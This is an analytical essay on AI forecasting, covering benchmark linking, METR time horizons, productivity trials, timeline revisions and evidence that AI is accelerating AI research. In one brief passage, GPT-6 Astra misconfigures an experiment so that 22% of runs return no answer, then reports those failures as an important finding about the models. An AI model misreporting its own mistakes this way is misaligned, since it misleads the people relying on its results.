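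Once a benchmark saturates, researchers move to a harder one, and the trend breaks. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, an audit by Costa (2026), examines what happens when forecasters join the old results to the new ones. METR had measured seven models on two versions of its time-horizon tasks. Among those models, each doubling of the horizon on the old version corresponded to a roughly 2.3-fold increase on the new one (95% confidence interval 2.0 to 2.6). A horizon that doubled every seven months on the old tasks would therefore double in less than six on the new ones, even though the models were the same.

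Costa also compared six models tested on both MMLU and MMLU-Pro, a harder exam with more answer choices. Each extra point on MMLU went with about 1.3 extra points on MMLU-Pro, so progress looked faster on the harder exam. When scores were converted to log-odds, the gains were almost equal. The apparent speed-up therefore seems to come from the choice of scale, though six models are too few to rule out a real difference. Costa estimates that reliably detecting a 10% difference would take about 23 to 31 models tested on both exams.

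### How Epoch AI joins the tests

The Epoch Capabilities Index estimates every model's capability and every benchmark's difficulty and slope at the same time, so no one has to chain tests together by hand. In the version that Ho and colleagues describe, a program starts with all capabilities and difficulties at zero, then adjusts them to minimize the squared gaps between predicted and actual scores, with a small penalty to discourage extreme values.

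A simplified example with three models shows how this method compares models that have never taken the same test. Both tests have a slope of 1, and the old one has a difficulty of 0. Model A scores 90% on the old test, so its capability is ln(90/10), or 2.20. Model B scores 97% on the old test, which gives it a capability of 3.48, and 20% on the new one. The new test's difficulty is therefore 3.48 − ln(20/80), or 4.86. Model C takes only the new test and scores 60%, so its capability is 4.86 + ln(60/40), or 5.27. That is about 3.1 units higher than A's.

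The comparison depends heavily on B. If B had scored 98% on the old test instead of 97%, C's estimated capability would have been 0.4 units higher, even if C's own scores were the same. Links between old and new tests are weakest when the models tested on both score near the top of one or the bottom of the other. The real index is more stable because it has many overlapping models and tests. It combines 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI, and leaves out any model with fewer than four results.

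The data determine only the differences between models, so someone has to choose the scale's zero point and unit size. Ho and colleagues gave WinoGrande, a common-sense test, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. The public index sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so one of Ho and colleagues' units equals roughly 24 points on the public index. When the index was new, a five-point gain corresponded to about a doubling of METR's time horizon.

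The method assumes that one number can describe a model, but an overall score can hide differences between subjects. In Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, GPT-6 Astra led the overall index with 166, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1's 164. It scored 170 in mathematics but 164 in software engineering, where Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167, so a forecaster who cares about software would have ranked Claude Fable 5.1 first.

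The choice of tests also affects the index. Ho and colleagues think their tests probably favour mathematics and reasoning, and any flaws in the benchmarks carry over to the index. Because it is calculated from average scores rather than answers to single questions, splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would double its influence. The estimated difficulty of a very new test is especially uncertain, and probably too high, because most models are still at the flat bottom of its curve. If so, sceptics who cite the hardest tests as proof of how far AI has to go may be reading too much into them.

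Ho and colleagues also used their scale to forecast three years ahead. They put the yearly gain at 0.55 units, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.45 to 0.67, extended the trend to October 2028, and converted the result into a METR time horizon:

horizon in minutes = e^(3.69C − 4.58).

The forecast time horizon is 17 weeks, with a 95% interval from 2.6 to 30 weeks. These appear to be weeks of 168 hours. GPT-5's capability of 2.65 plus three years of growth at 0.45 units a year gives 4.0, which the formula converts to about 26,000 minutes, or 2.6 weeks of 168 hours. In 40-hour working weeks, the interval would be about 11 to 126. The same calculation with 0.67 units a year gives the upper end, 30 weeks, so the interval seems to reflect uncertainty about the growth rate alone. A rate of 0.55 gives about 8 weeks, so the published 17 must rest on a higher starting point. Although the interval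 covers an elevenfold range, it leaves out possible errors in converting capability to time horizon and the chance that the trend will change.

### The latest scores against the trend

The trend had already changed once. Epoch AI found that the best reasoning models gained 14 points a year on the public index from September 2024, while the best models without reasoning had gained 6. Using data from 1 September 2026, it projected a record score of 168 for 12 November, with a 90% prediction interval of 164.5 to 174.

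Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on 9 November, at the top of that interval. The score was six points above the line, or about five months ahead of it. The previous record, 169, was within about two points of the line in late October.

Someone who expects acceleration can fairly count this as evidence. GPT-6.2 Astra roughly matched the score within weeks, so that result is unlikely to be a quirk of one model. But even if the pace of progress had not changed, a new record would land above the interval about one time in twenty, and the scores are uncertain by several points. Claude Fable 5's score of 162.5, for example, has a 90% interval from 159 to 166.

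Scores also change after publication because Epoch AI refits the whole index as results come in. Lee's figures of 166 for GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Claude Fable 5.1 had risen to 169 and 166 by the time Claude Fable 5.2 came out. At 14 points a year, a revision of two or three points equals about two months of progress.

Ho and colleagues tested how well their method detects acceleration by running it on simulated data. It usually detected a doubling in the pace of progress within two or three months, but it also gave false alarms in 38% of cases with no acceleration. They recommend treating such a signal as a reason to investigate, and it seems reasonable to treat November's scores the same way.

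### How little data connects the measures

Some forecasters would rather predict ability from training compute, since they can estimate how much compute companies will buy. To do that, they need models whose training compute and ability are both known. Costa collected public records on 62 notable AI systems up to 12 August 2026 and found only seven with both an estimate of training compute and a 50% time horizon from METR.

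Compute estimates and METR time horizons are mostly available for different models. All 35 open-weight systems had a compute estimate, but none had a METR horizon. Of the 27 closed systems, whose parameters are secret, 26 had a horizon but 19 had no compute estimate, including every closed model from 2026 in the sample. A curve relating compute to time horizon can therefore be fitted to only a few older models, and anyone using it to forecast a new model's horizon has to assume that the relationship hasn't changed since companies stopped releasing compute figures.

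Most of the results also come from one source. METR's time-horizon programme supplied 52 of the 71 measurements that Costa counted, or 73%. If METR's tasks suit language models unusually well or badly, most of the results will share that error. Costa doesn't blame METR for this, and says its documentation made the audit possible.

Costa lists affiliations with the California company AIx4All, the technology services firm HCLTech, a genomics programme in Brasília and a cancer biology programme at a children's research institute in Chicago. The paper presents the views as Costa's own and declares no outside funding. Costa chose the 62 systems and doesn't claim the list is complete, so a different sample would change the exact proportions. The central finding depends little on that choice, because it follows from what companies disclose and which models METR tests.

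A sceptic can use the audit to dismiss confident forecasts based on compute, but it doesn't support confident forecasts of late dates either, because a shortage of data makes it just as hard to show that progress will slow.

### Do higher scores mean faster work?

Two people can agree about future benchmark scores and still disagree by decades about when AGI will arrive. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize, who has argued that AGI is several decades away. An important difference between them is how much they think benchmark progress counts as progress towards AGI.

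*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial by METR that became the best-known evidence for the doubters. METR recruited 16 programmers who had worked on large open-source projects for an average of five years. The programmers listed 246 real tasks from those projects, mostly taking a few hours or less, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. When they could, most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

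In a study of programmers working on real open-source projects, the programmers expected AI to cut their working time by 24%, and outside experts in economics and machine learning predicted savings of nearly 40%. Tasks instead took 19% longer with AI, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 2% to 39% longer. Afterwards, the programmers still believed that AI had saved them 20%. By then, the best model could solve about 72% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that also draws on real open-source projects.

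A little arithmetic shows how a capable model can slow a good programmer down. Suppose a task takes T minutes by hand, and instructing the model and checking its work takes r minutes. The work is usable with probability p, and otherwise the programmer starts again. The expected time with AI is

r + (1 − p)T,

so AI saves time only if p is greater than r/T. If r is 25 minutes and the programmer could do the task in an hour, the model has to succeed more than 42% of the time. For a newcomer who would need three hours, 14% is enough. Programmers in the trial knew their projects very well, and they accepted fewer than 44% of the model's suggestions, so a slowdown isn't very surprising.

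The same arithmetic is a reason not to assume the slowdown will last. The hour-long task takes 64 minutes with AI when the success rate is 35%, but 37 minutes when it is 80%. Steady improvement in models can therefore turn a small loss of time into a large saving fairly quickly.

METR began another trial in August 2025, with newer tools, and reported in February 2026 that programmers from the original group now took about 18% less time with AI. Newly recruited programmers took about 4% less. Neither result was clearly different from zero, since the confidence intervals ran from 38% less to 9% more for the original group and from 15% less to 9% more for the new recruits. METR thought the trial probably underestimated the benefit, because 30% to 50% of the programmers said they had held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI, and those are likely to be tasks where AI helps most.

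The 2025 trial is good evidence that benchmark scores and users' own impressions can both mislead, but it is poor evidence of how useful models are at the end of 2026. It was also designed to study programmers who were unusually expert in the code they were working on, so its results are a bad guide to how much models help everyone else.

### What a model can do, and what it does every time

Kelly and colleagues (2026) measured reliability in *Humanity's First Exam*, a Google benchmark of 544 questions that are easy for people. They built it from questions that at least one model had already answered wrongly. The five best of the 18 models they tested answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. The average for those five fell to 86% when they had to answer correctly across repeated tries and close variants of each question.

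Kelly and colleagues argue that ordinary benchmarks measure what a model can do at its best and don't show what it can do every time. Two models could both score 90% in different ways. One might always answer the same 90% of the questions correctly and always fail the rest, while the other has a 90% chance on every question. Given three independent tries at each question, the first model would get at least one right answer on 90% of the questions and the second on 99.9%. If all three answers had to be right, the first would still score 90%, but the second would score 73%.

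The second model is better for someone who can easily check its answers, but worse for someone who can't. This helps explain why AI could solve famous mathematical problems while struggling with office work. An AI trying to prove a theorem needs only one correct attempt, because a computer can check each one. A company that lets an agent handle its invoices needs the agent to be right nearly every time, and may not notice its mistakes quickly.

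The remaining errors in *Humanity's First Exam* were also uneven. Visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with it than with text. Optimists can take this as a specific weakness for developers to fix. But it also means that more compute per answer, which has helped models so much in mathematics, may not improve every weak area. Mollick finds that the gaps in Claude Fable 5.2 are no longer mainly simple errors, which makes them harder to describe. They are probably also harder to turn into benchmark questions.

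Epoch AI found examples of those gaps when it tested models on its own work. Hong and colleagues gave six models 11 tasks and graded the results by the standards they apply to employees. The best score was the 65% mentioned earlier, but a manager would have rejected or revised every piece of work. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on the tested models' output so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported those failures as an important finding about the models. Claude Fable 5.1, given many examples of Epoch AI's style, designed a chart too crowded to read easily.

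A score of 65% doesn't mean that 65% of the work is automated or that models are 65% of the way there, because they may have met only the easier requirements. That would be some reason to doubt that they will meet the rest soon. But once a model meets all the requirements of a task, an employer can hand the whole task over, so usefulness can jump even when the score rises gradually. This had already happened with one of Epoch AI's tasks, making basic charts. Claude Fable 5.1 usually made an acceptable chart on its first try, so the researchers removed the task from the test and now partly automate it.

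## Why do forecasters draw different dates from the same trend?

Forecasters can accept the same measurements and still give dates years apart. For example, most people in the debate agree that METR's time horizon has grown roughly exponentially, and many build forecasts on it. To get a date, they also have to decide how long a task AI needs to be able to do and whether the horizon will keep doubling at the same rate, neither of which METR can measure.

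### From a time horizon to a date

If the horizon doubles at a steady rate,

waiting time = doubling time × log₂(required horizon / present horizon).

In May 2026 the longest 80% horizon was 3 hours 6 minutes, for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos, according to Blockchain News. Suppose someone is waiting for AI that can do a task that takes a skilled person a year, or about 2,000 hours of work. That is about 645 times the May horizon (2,000/3.1). The base-2 logarithm of 645 is about 9.3, which is the number of doublings still to come. At four months per doubling, the wait is about 37 months, until June 2029.

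Someone else might ask for three work-years and think that each doubling takes 5.5 months. That means 10.9 doublings and a wait of 60 months, until May 2031. Another forecaster might ask for one work-year but expect each doubling to take 10% less time than the last, starting at four months. The doubling times then form a geometric series, and the wait is

4 × (1 − 0.9^9.3) / (1 − 0.9) ≈ 25 months,

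which ends in June 2028. The table gives the wait in months from May 2026 for these and some other assumptions.

| Doubling time | One work-year | Three work-years | 100 work-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 65 | 76 | 112 |
| 5.5 months | 51 | 60 | 88 |
| 4 months | 37 | 44 | 64 |
| 4 months, then 10% shorter each time | 25 | 27 | 33 |

The required task length has a fairly small effect on the forecast date. If the horizon doubles every four months, requiring tasks a hundred times as long adds only 27 months. Similarly, misjudging the present horizon by a factor of two moves the date by only one doubling time. An error in the doubling time matters more because it changes the entire wait proportionally.

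If doublings keep getting shorter, the required length hardly matters, because the waiting time can never exceed 4/0.1 = 40 months, at which point the horizon would be infinite. Present ability hardly matters either. By the same arithmetic, an AI that could manage only one-second tasks in May 2026 would reach a work-year in 36 months, just 11 months after one that started at 3.1 hours. The blogger titotal made this objection in 2025 to the forecasting model behind *AI 2027*, which gave substantial weight to such a curve. Defenders can reply that an infinite horizon isn't absurd. A person who can run a two-year project can probably run a four-year one, so beyond some length AI might have no new skills left to learn. That may be true, but forecasters can't use it to work out how fast the doubling times should shrink.

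The data don't determine the shape of the curve. METR uses an exponential because it fitted the data for models released from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola did. A hyperbola is a curve that reaches infinity on a fixed date. METR doesn't use an S-shaped curve because it has seen no sign of growth slowing, and until growth slows, small differences in the data produce very different estimates of the ceiling. This sensitivity is a good reason not to forecast a particular ceiling, but it isn't evidence that growth has no ceiling.

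The trend has also steepened. METR first estimated that horizons doubled every seven months, and recent estimates are closer to four. Doubling times may keep shrinking, or the trend may have switched once from one steady rate to a faster one. Epoch AI compared several curves by how well each predicted data left out of the fit, and attributed the acceleration it found to reasoning models. This is weak evidence for a single switch.

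Part of the steepening came from a change in the tasks. In January 2026, METR enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228 by adding 73 and removing 15. It also revised 53 others, and the trend was steeper on the new version (METR, 2026). The long tasks matter most for measuring the newest models, but only five of the 31 had times from people who had done them. The rest relied on estimates.

### How the AI Futures Project moved its dates

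The AI Futures Project publishes its assumptions when it revises a forecast, so outsiders can see why the dates changed. *AI 2027* describes an intelligence explosion in 2027, in which AI systems improve their successors faster and faster. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Daniel Kokotajlo's median for that event had already slipped to 2028 when the scenario came out. The team kept 2027 because Kokotajlo still thought it the most likely year, and because changing it would have been annoying. Other members had medians as late as the early 2030s. The post suggested treating the scenario as roughly an 80th-percentile case for speed, so people who took the title as the group's central forecast expected the explosion sooner than the group did.

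In December 2025 the group introduced a new model, and its dates moved later. Most of the change came from switching models rather than from disappointing news about AI. The new model forecasts when an "Automated Coder" will arrive, meaning AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. Kokotajlo's median was late 2029, and Eli Lifland's was early 2032.

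The dates moved earlier again within months, as *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) explained in April. Kokotajlo and Lifland had both been assuming a doubling time of 5.5 months. Kokotajlo cut this to 4 and Lifland to 4.5, citing METR's new task suite and strong results from new models. Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the 80% horizon an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

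With May's horizon of 3.1 hours, Kokotajlo's two changes shorten the wait in the simple formula from 60 months to 37. The faster doubling alone would have shortened it by about 16 months, and the lower requirement alone by about 9. The doubling time at least came from data, but nobody has measured how long a horizon AI needs before it can replace software engineers, and one impressive model is weak evidence for dividing that requirement by three.

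| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

The group had supported its April forecast by noting that events were moving at about 65% of the pace of *AI 2027*. Critics objected that the figure mostly reflected things like benchmark scores and data-centre construction. By the group's own estimate, AI was speeding up research by only 17% as much as the scenario had predicted. The objection was serious because the scenario depends on AI speeding up research, and building data centres faster wouldn't produce an intelligence explosion.

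By August the group had its own doubts about time horizons. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, wrote that it was unclear whether any finite horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, and added forecasts based on company revenue and on coding uplift. Coding uplift is how many times faster programmers work with AI than without it. A value of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so the group assumed that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially:

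waiting time = doubling time × log₂((required uplift − 1) / (present uplift − 1)).

Kokotajlo put present uplift at 2, the required uplift at 20 and the doubling time at 5 months. That gives 5 × log₂(19/1), or 21 months, and a date of May 2028.

This method is much more sensitive to the starting value. Kokotajlo treated an uplift of 1.04, from METR's trial, as roughly a lower bound, and an internal survey at Anthropic had given an average of 4. The wait is 44 months if the starting value is 1.04 and 13 months if it is 4.

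Kokotajlo was encouraged that time horizons, uplift and revenue all gave similar dates. But the same person had chosen the inputs for all three, and the group acknowledged that it might have been subconsciously biased towards its existing views.

The three authors also disagreed with each other, though they used the same model and evidence. Brendan Halstead's median for the Automated Coder was January 2029, between Kokotajlo's and Lifland's. They roughly agreed on how soon it could happen, with 10th percentiles all in the first half of 2027. But they differed by 40 years on how late it could happen, with 90th percentiles of April 2030 for Kokotajlo, January 2050 for Halstead and October 2070 for Lifland.

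### Is AI speeding up its own development?

Doubling times are more likely to keep shrinking if AI speeds up AI research. METR investigated this at Anthropic from August to October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR used the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks, interviewed about 15 employees, and examined internal data on benchmarks, compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

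METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but it wouldn't be surprised if the figure were near 1.3 or 3. The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores on it had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

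Including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports that METR considered two explanations: Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. If the earlier scores were too low, some of the acceleration isn't real.

METR also guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), other causes probably mattered more in late 2025, and METR is confident that faster growth in training compute isn't the explanation.

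Outsiders can't check the reasoning behind the 80%. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said it did this because the information could help other developers move faster. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and neither METR's researchers nor Anthropic's were sure how to weigh it.

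Public models give weaker evidence that progress is accelerating. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement), Mowshowitz (2026) concedes that public models alone could be read as showing a single jump at Mythos with no change in the rate of progress. Mowshowitz thinks that reading is untenable once Anthropic's unreleased models are included. So the people best placed to judge whether progress is accelerating are those with access to unreleased models.

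#### How much faster are the researchers?

A doubling of overall progress would mean that AI was helping researchers a great deal, as Cotra (2026) calculated in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and hadn't seen the redacted evidence.

A model's ability depends on its training compute and on how efficiently its developer's methods turn that compute into ability. Suppose each normally contributes half of the growth in ability. If overall progress doubles in speed while compute keeps growing at its usual rate, better methods have to supply all the extra growth, so they have to improve (2 − 0.5)/0.5 = 3 times as fast as usual. If methods normally contribute two-thirds of the growth, they have to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty.

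Better methods in turn come from researchers' labour and compute for experiments. If both matter equally, progress is proportional to the square root of labour times experimental compute. With the same compute, doubling progress takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times. As researchers use up the easy ideas, they need still more labour to keep up the pace, so Cotra arrives at an uplift of very roughly 10. This is as if each researcher did ten days' work in a day, without the time that a team of ten would spend coordinating.

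Anthropic's staff informally put their uplift at about 12, surprisingly close to Cotra's figure. The agreement is less impressive because the range of possible answers is so wide. If AI caused all of the acceleration and methods normally contribute half of progress, METR's low figure of 1.3 would imply an uplift of about 2.6, and its high figure of 3 would imply 25, even before allowing for ideas getting harder to find.

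Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that Cotra's assumption that experimental compute stays the same is unlikely to hold. A company whose researchers can test more ideas has a strong incentive to buy more compute. Tadepalli uses a formula in which progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, and concludes that AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration once the extra compute is included.

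In a simple version of the argument, if progress in methods tripled with no extra compute, labour had to increase by a factor of 3^(1/0.55), or 7.4. If labour and compute grew together, each only had to triple, and labour contributed 55% of the extra growth in logarithmic terms. Taking 55% of METR's 80% gives 44%. METR had ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation, but compute for experiments is a separate quantity. One can still say that AI caused the extra spending and so deserves some credit for what the compute achieved. But the distinction matters for forecasting, because a speed-up that depends on buying more compute will last only as long as the company can keep buying it.

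#### Evidence from individual researchers

Measurements of individual work are mostly lower than the uplift Cotra inferred. In a survey from METR (2026), technical workers estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.4 to 2, depending on the question, and their speed by 3. They put the value multiplier at 1.3 for March 2025 and 2 for March 2026, and expected it to be 2.5 for March 2027. METR sees tentative reasons to doubt answers this high. Programmers in its 2025 trial believed AI was saving them time when it was slowing them down.

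METR's next trial probably understated the benefit of AI, and it had other problems besides the held-back tasks. More and more developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI (METR, 2026). METR had also cut their pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have changed who signed up, and it couldn't reliably time people who ran several agents at once.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) tries to avoid these problems by giving every participant some AI. Participants had eight hours to make a training script run faster, and METR randomly assigned them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The pilot was small and used a single task with easily measured results. But it compared two models released in the same year, so the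 speed-up over no AI at all could be considerably larger.

Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because the figure counts lines of code regardless of their quality.

#### Google DeepMind's different answer

Google DeepMind reported in October that it had seen no significant speed-up in its own progress. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), AI wrote most of the company's production code, yet its internal measure of model ability had risen at a steady rate. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. Google DeepMind attributed Gemini 4 Argon's unusually high score to more compute and organisational investment.

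Its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, gave a different impression in an interview published on 29 November. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that he called AI's role in building its successors a major factor in recent gains. The company's progress may have changed in the intervening weeks, or AI may have been helping without lifting progress above the old trend.

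Both companies' findings could be correct, since the companies have different models and measure ability differently. The 88% doesn't contradict a large uplift, because a programmer who spends five minutes steering an hour's work still counts as having contributed. But Google DeepMind's steady trend is a reason not to assume that METR's finding at Anthropic holds everywhere.

### A result the model had almost ruled out

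Few forecasters had expected METR's result. According to Mowshowitz, Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. Mowshowitz found the general surprise odd. Six weeks earlier, Anthropic had already estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 in its documentation for Claude Opus 5.5. Earlier in the year, Todd had judged in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that AI was making researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to speed up progress much.

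The AI Futures Project was surprised too. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred from METR's report that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. (Taking 80% of the extra speed in METR's estimate of 1.9 gives 1 + 0.8 × 0.9, or about 1.7.) In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive of the three, had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November. On this measure, the world was five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario, although earlier in the year the group had judged AI's effect on research to be well behind it.

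All the group's forecasters now expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows development. A company with this technology would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than employ the best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo gave this milestone only an even chance of arriving before 2029. The forecasters also see a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

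Some of these dates come from simple extrapolation. Extending the recent rate of progress in research taste, the skill of choosing which experiments to run, gives a date between July and the end of 2027, depending on the assumptions. Extending the uplift reported by staff gives mid-2028. The group also returned to its full model and kept only the simulated histories in which AI was speeding up progress by 1.7 times in November 2026. In those histories, the median date for the Superhuman AI Researcher was February 2027. The date was later when the group kept only the histories that also had a speed-up of 1.2 times in May, because this excluded histories in which AI's contribution was growing faster.

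Filtering a model in this way is risky when the model gave the result such a low probability. The histories that remain are a small part of the original forecast, and if the model was wrong about the present, it may also be wrong about what happens next. Lifland and colleagues looked for the mistake but reached no firm conclusion.

Filtering also treats METR's estimate as a fact. Suppose someone trusted the model's 4%, and thought METR would report a figure like this 80% of the time if the acceleration were real and 20% of the time if it weren't. The probability that it was real would then be

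0.04 × 0.8 / (0.04 × 0.8 + 0.96 × 0.2) ≈ 14%.

Those reliability figures are invented, and the group has good reason to trust its August model less than they imply. Still, a careful forecaster should probably have moved only part of the way to METR's estimate. The group said that other evidence had also influenced it, but that METR's report was the biggest single source.

### Lifland and Erdil on what benchmarks show

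The trend may also measure the wrong thing, which is the main point of disagreement between Lifland and Ege Erdil. Lifland's median forecast for AGI was about 2031 at the time of a tweet, cited by Epoch AI, about their dispute. Erdil, who gives benchmark scores less weight, has argued that AGI is several decades away.

Erdil's side can point out that the tests are tidier than real work. Epoch AI notes that the research problems in RE-Bench give quick feedback and rarely involve several tasks at once, whereas real AI research can involve millions of lines of code. METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and that they do substantially worse when people judge the work as a whole than when a program scores it. According to Newsroom America, the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor wasn't surprised that models fell short on the open-ended tasks in METR's November tests.

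AI's progress on messy tasks may follow the same kind of curve as its progress on tidy ones, only further back. METR found similar exponential trends in several fields, starting from different levels. If AI's time horizon on messy work is a hundredth of its horizon on tidy work, it is 6.6 doublings behind, or 27 months if the horizon doubles every four months. That would delay AGI by about two years. A delay of decades would require AI to improve much more slowly on messy work, or messy work to include steps that getting better at tidy tasks won't help with.

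Revenue is some evidence against Erdil's view, because customers pay for work they find useful. The AI Digest's respondents expected fast progress, but they forecast only about half the revenue that the leading companies reached. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had annualised revenue of more than $2.5 billion nine months after its release, according to Kokotajlo and colleagues. But a company can pay a great deal for AI that does part of a job, so revenue doesn't show how close AI is to doing all of it.

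### Waiting for people to trust it

Forecasters who agree about what models will be able to do can still disagree about how soon people will use those abilities. After METR measured Mythos, Pethokoukis (2026) argued in *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* that a new record wouldn't by itself persuade large American companies to hand over control.

Forecasters give different dates partly because they require different levels of reliability. An employer who can tolerate one failure in five can use the 80% horizon, but many need something closer to 99%. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would take many more tasks, and they would have to be very short. If long tasks were chains of equally risky steps, the 99% horizon would be about a twenty-second of the 80% horizon (ln 0.99/ln 0.8). Closing that gap would take about 4.5 doublings, or 18 months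 if the horizon doubles every four months. Real tasks don't follow this pattern exactly, but a customer who needs 99% reliability and a developer who accepts 80% could reasonably draw dates about a year and a half apart from the same trend.

AI companies can use AI in their own research without waiting for cautious customers to adopt it. If this speeds up AI development, capabilities could advance well ahead of their use elsewhere. A forecaster who looks at AI laboratories will then expect change much sooner than one who looks at insurance companies or hospitals, where people must first rewrite procedures and decide who is responsible for mistakes.

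### Patel changes his forecast and Erdil keeps a late date

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel once wrote that models were becoming impressive as fast as forecasters with early dates predicted, but useful only as fast as those with late dates predicted. Earlier in 2026, Patel still thought superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, published on 13 November 2026, Patel reports a change of mind and expects AI to equal the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030.

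A major reason was the speed of AI's advance in mathematics. This advance is good evidence against the idea that models can't produce original work, but weaker evidence about how well they can do AI research. A computer can check a proof in Lean at little cost, whereas a new training method may need an expensive experiment before anyone knows whether it works.

Erdil gave 2040 as the median date for full automation in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), a debate that Patel published two weeks later. Erdil also gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. In earlier writing, Erdil had argued that AI lacked abilities that benchmarks barely test, such as staying coherent over long projects, and that automated researchers would run short of compute for experiments. If labour can't replace compute, even a very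 large increase in the number of automated researchers would soon stop helping much.

A date of 2040 is hard to get from METR's trend by changing the required horizon. At four months per doubling, the 80% horizon would pass eight billion work-years by the middle of 2040. For the horizon to reach one work-year only in 2040, doublings would have to average about 18 months, far slower than any METR has measured. So Erdil's median makes sense only if the trend slows greatly, or if models with a long horizon on METR's tasks would still be unable to do a large part of human work.

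## How do company claims and model launches shape expectations?

Forecasters get their ideas about AI from trend lines, but also from hearing what company leaders promise, trying new models, and reading what other people think of them. The launch of GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 changed many people's expectations, although the model did about as well as existing trends predicted.

### What Altman said about GPT-5

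In March 2024, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Sam Altman*) that he expected the "delta" between GPT-4 and GPT-5 to be "the same as between 4 and 3". He also said that OpenAI releases models in stages to give people and institutions time to adapt, and wondered whether it should take smaller steps, since people still felt sudden leaps.

By July 2025 Altman was less measured. On a comedian's podcast, he described giving GPT-5 a question he couldn't answer himself and feeling "useless relative to the AI", according to Business Today's *Sam Altman says AI might one day solve questions* (2025). Windows Central reports that he also compared the model's development to the Manhattan Project. At the launch, according to Arise News, he likened GPT-3 to a high-school student, GPT-4 to a college student and GPT-5 to an expert with a PhD. Semafor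 reports that he also acknowledged that GPT-5 was not AGI and still couldn't learn continuously.

### A bad launch and an ordinary result

Some of the problems with GPT-5's launch had little to do with the model's ability. GPT-5 is a system of several models, and a router chooses which one answers each question. *GPT-5 Takeoff Encounters Turbulence* reports that the router failed at first, that the launch included misleading graphs, and that OpenAI removed older models from ChatGPT without notice. Many users missed one of these, GPT-4o, for its warmer manner. OpenAI restored GPT-4o within days, and Altman told reporters that the company had "totally screwed up some things on the rollout", as Roytburg (2025) reports in *Sam Altman admits OpenAI ‘totally screwed up’ its GPT-5 launch*.

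The press drew conclusions about AI as a whole from GPT-5. Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt* cites headlines in which New Scientist said the model's modest gains suggested a slowdown and the Financial Times asked whether AI was hitting a wall. Programmers were more positive. One quoted in Tangermann's *Evidence Grows That GPT-5 Is a Bit of a Dud* called the model "very good" but thought it seemed a year late. Researchers at Princeton found that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 was more accurate than GPT-5 on one of their tests, but running the test cost $400 with Claude and $30 with GPT-5.

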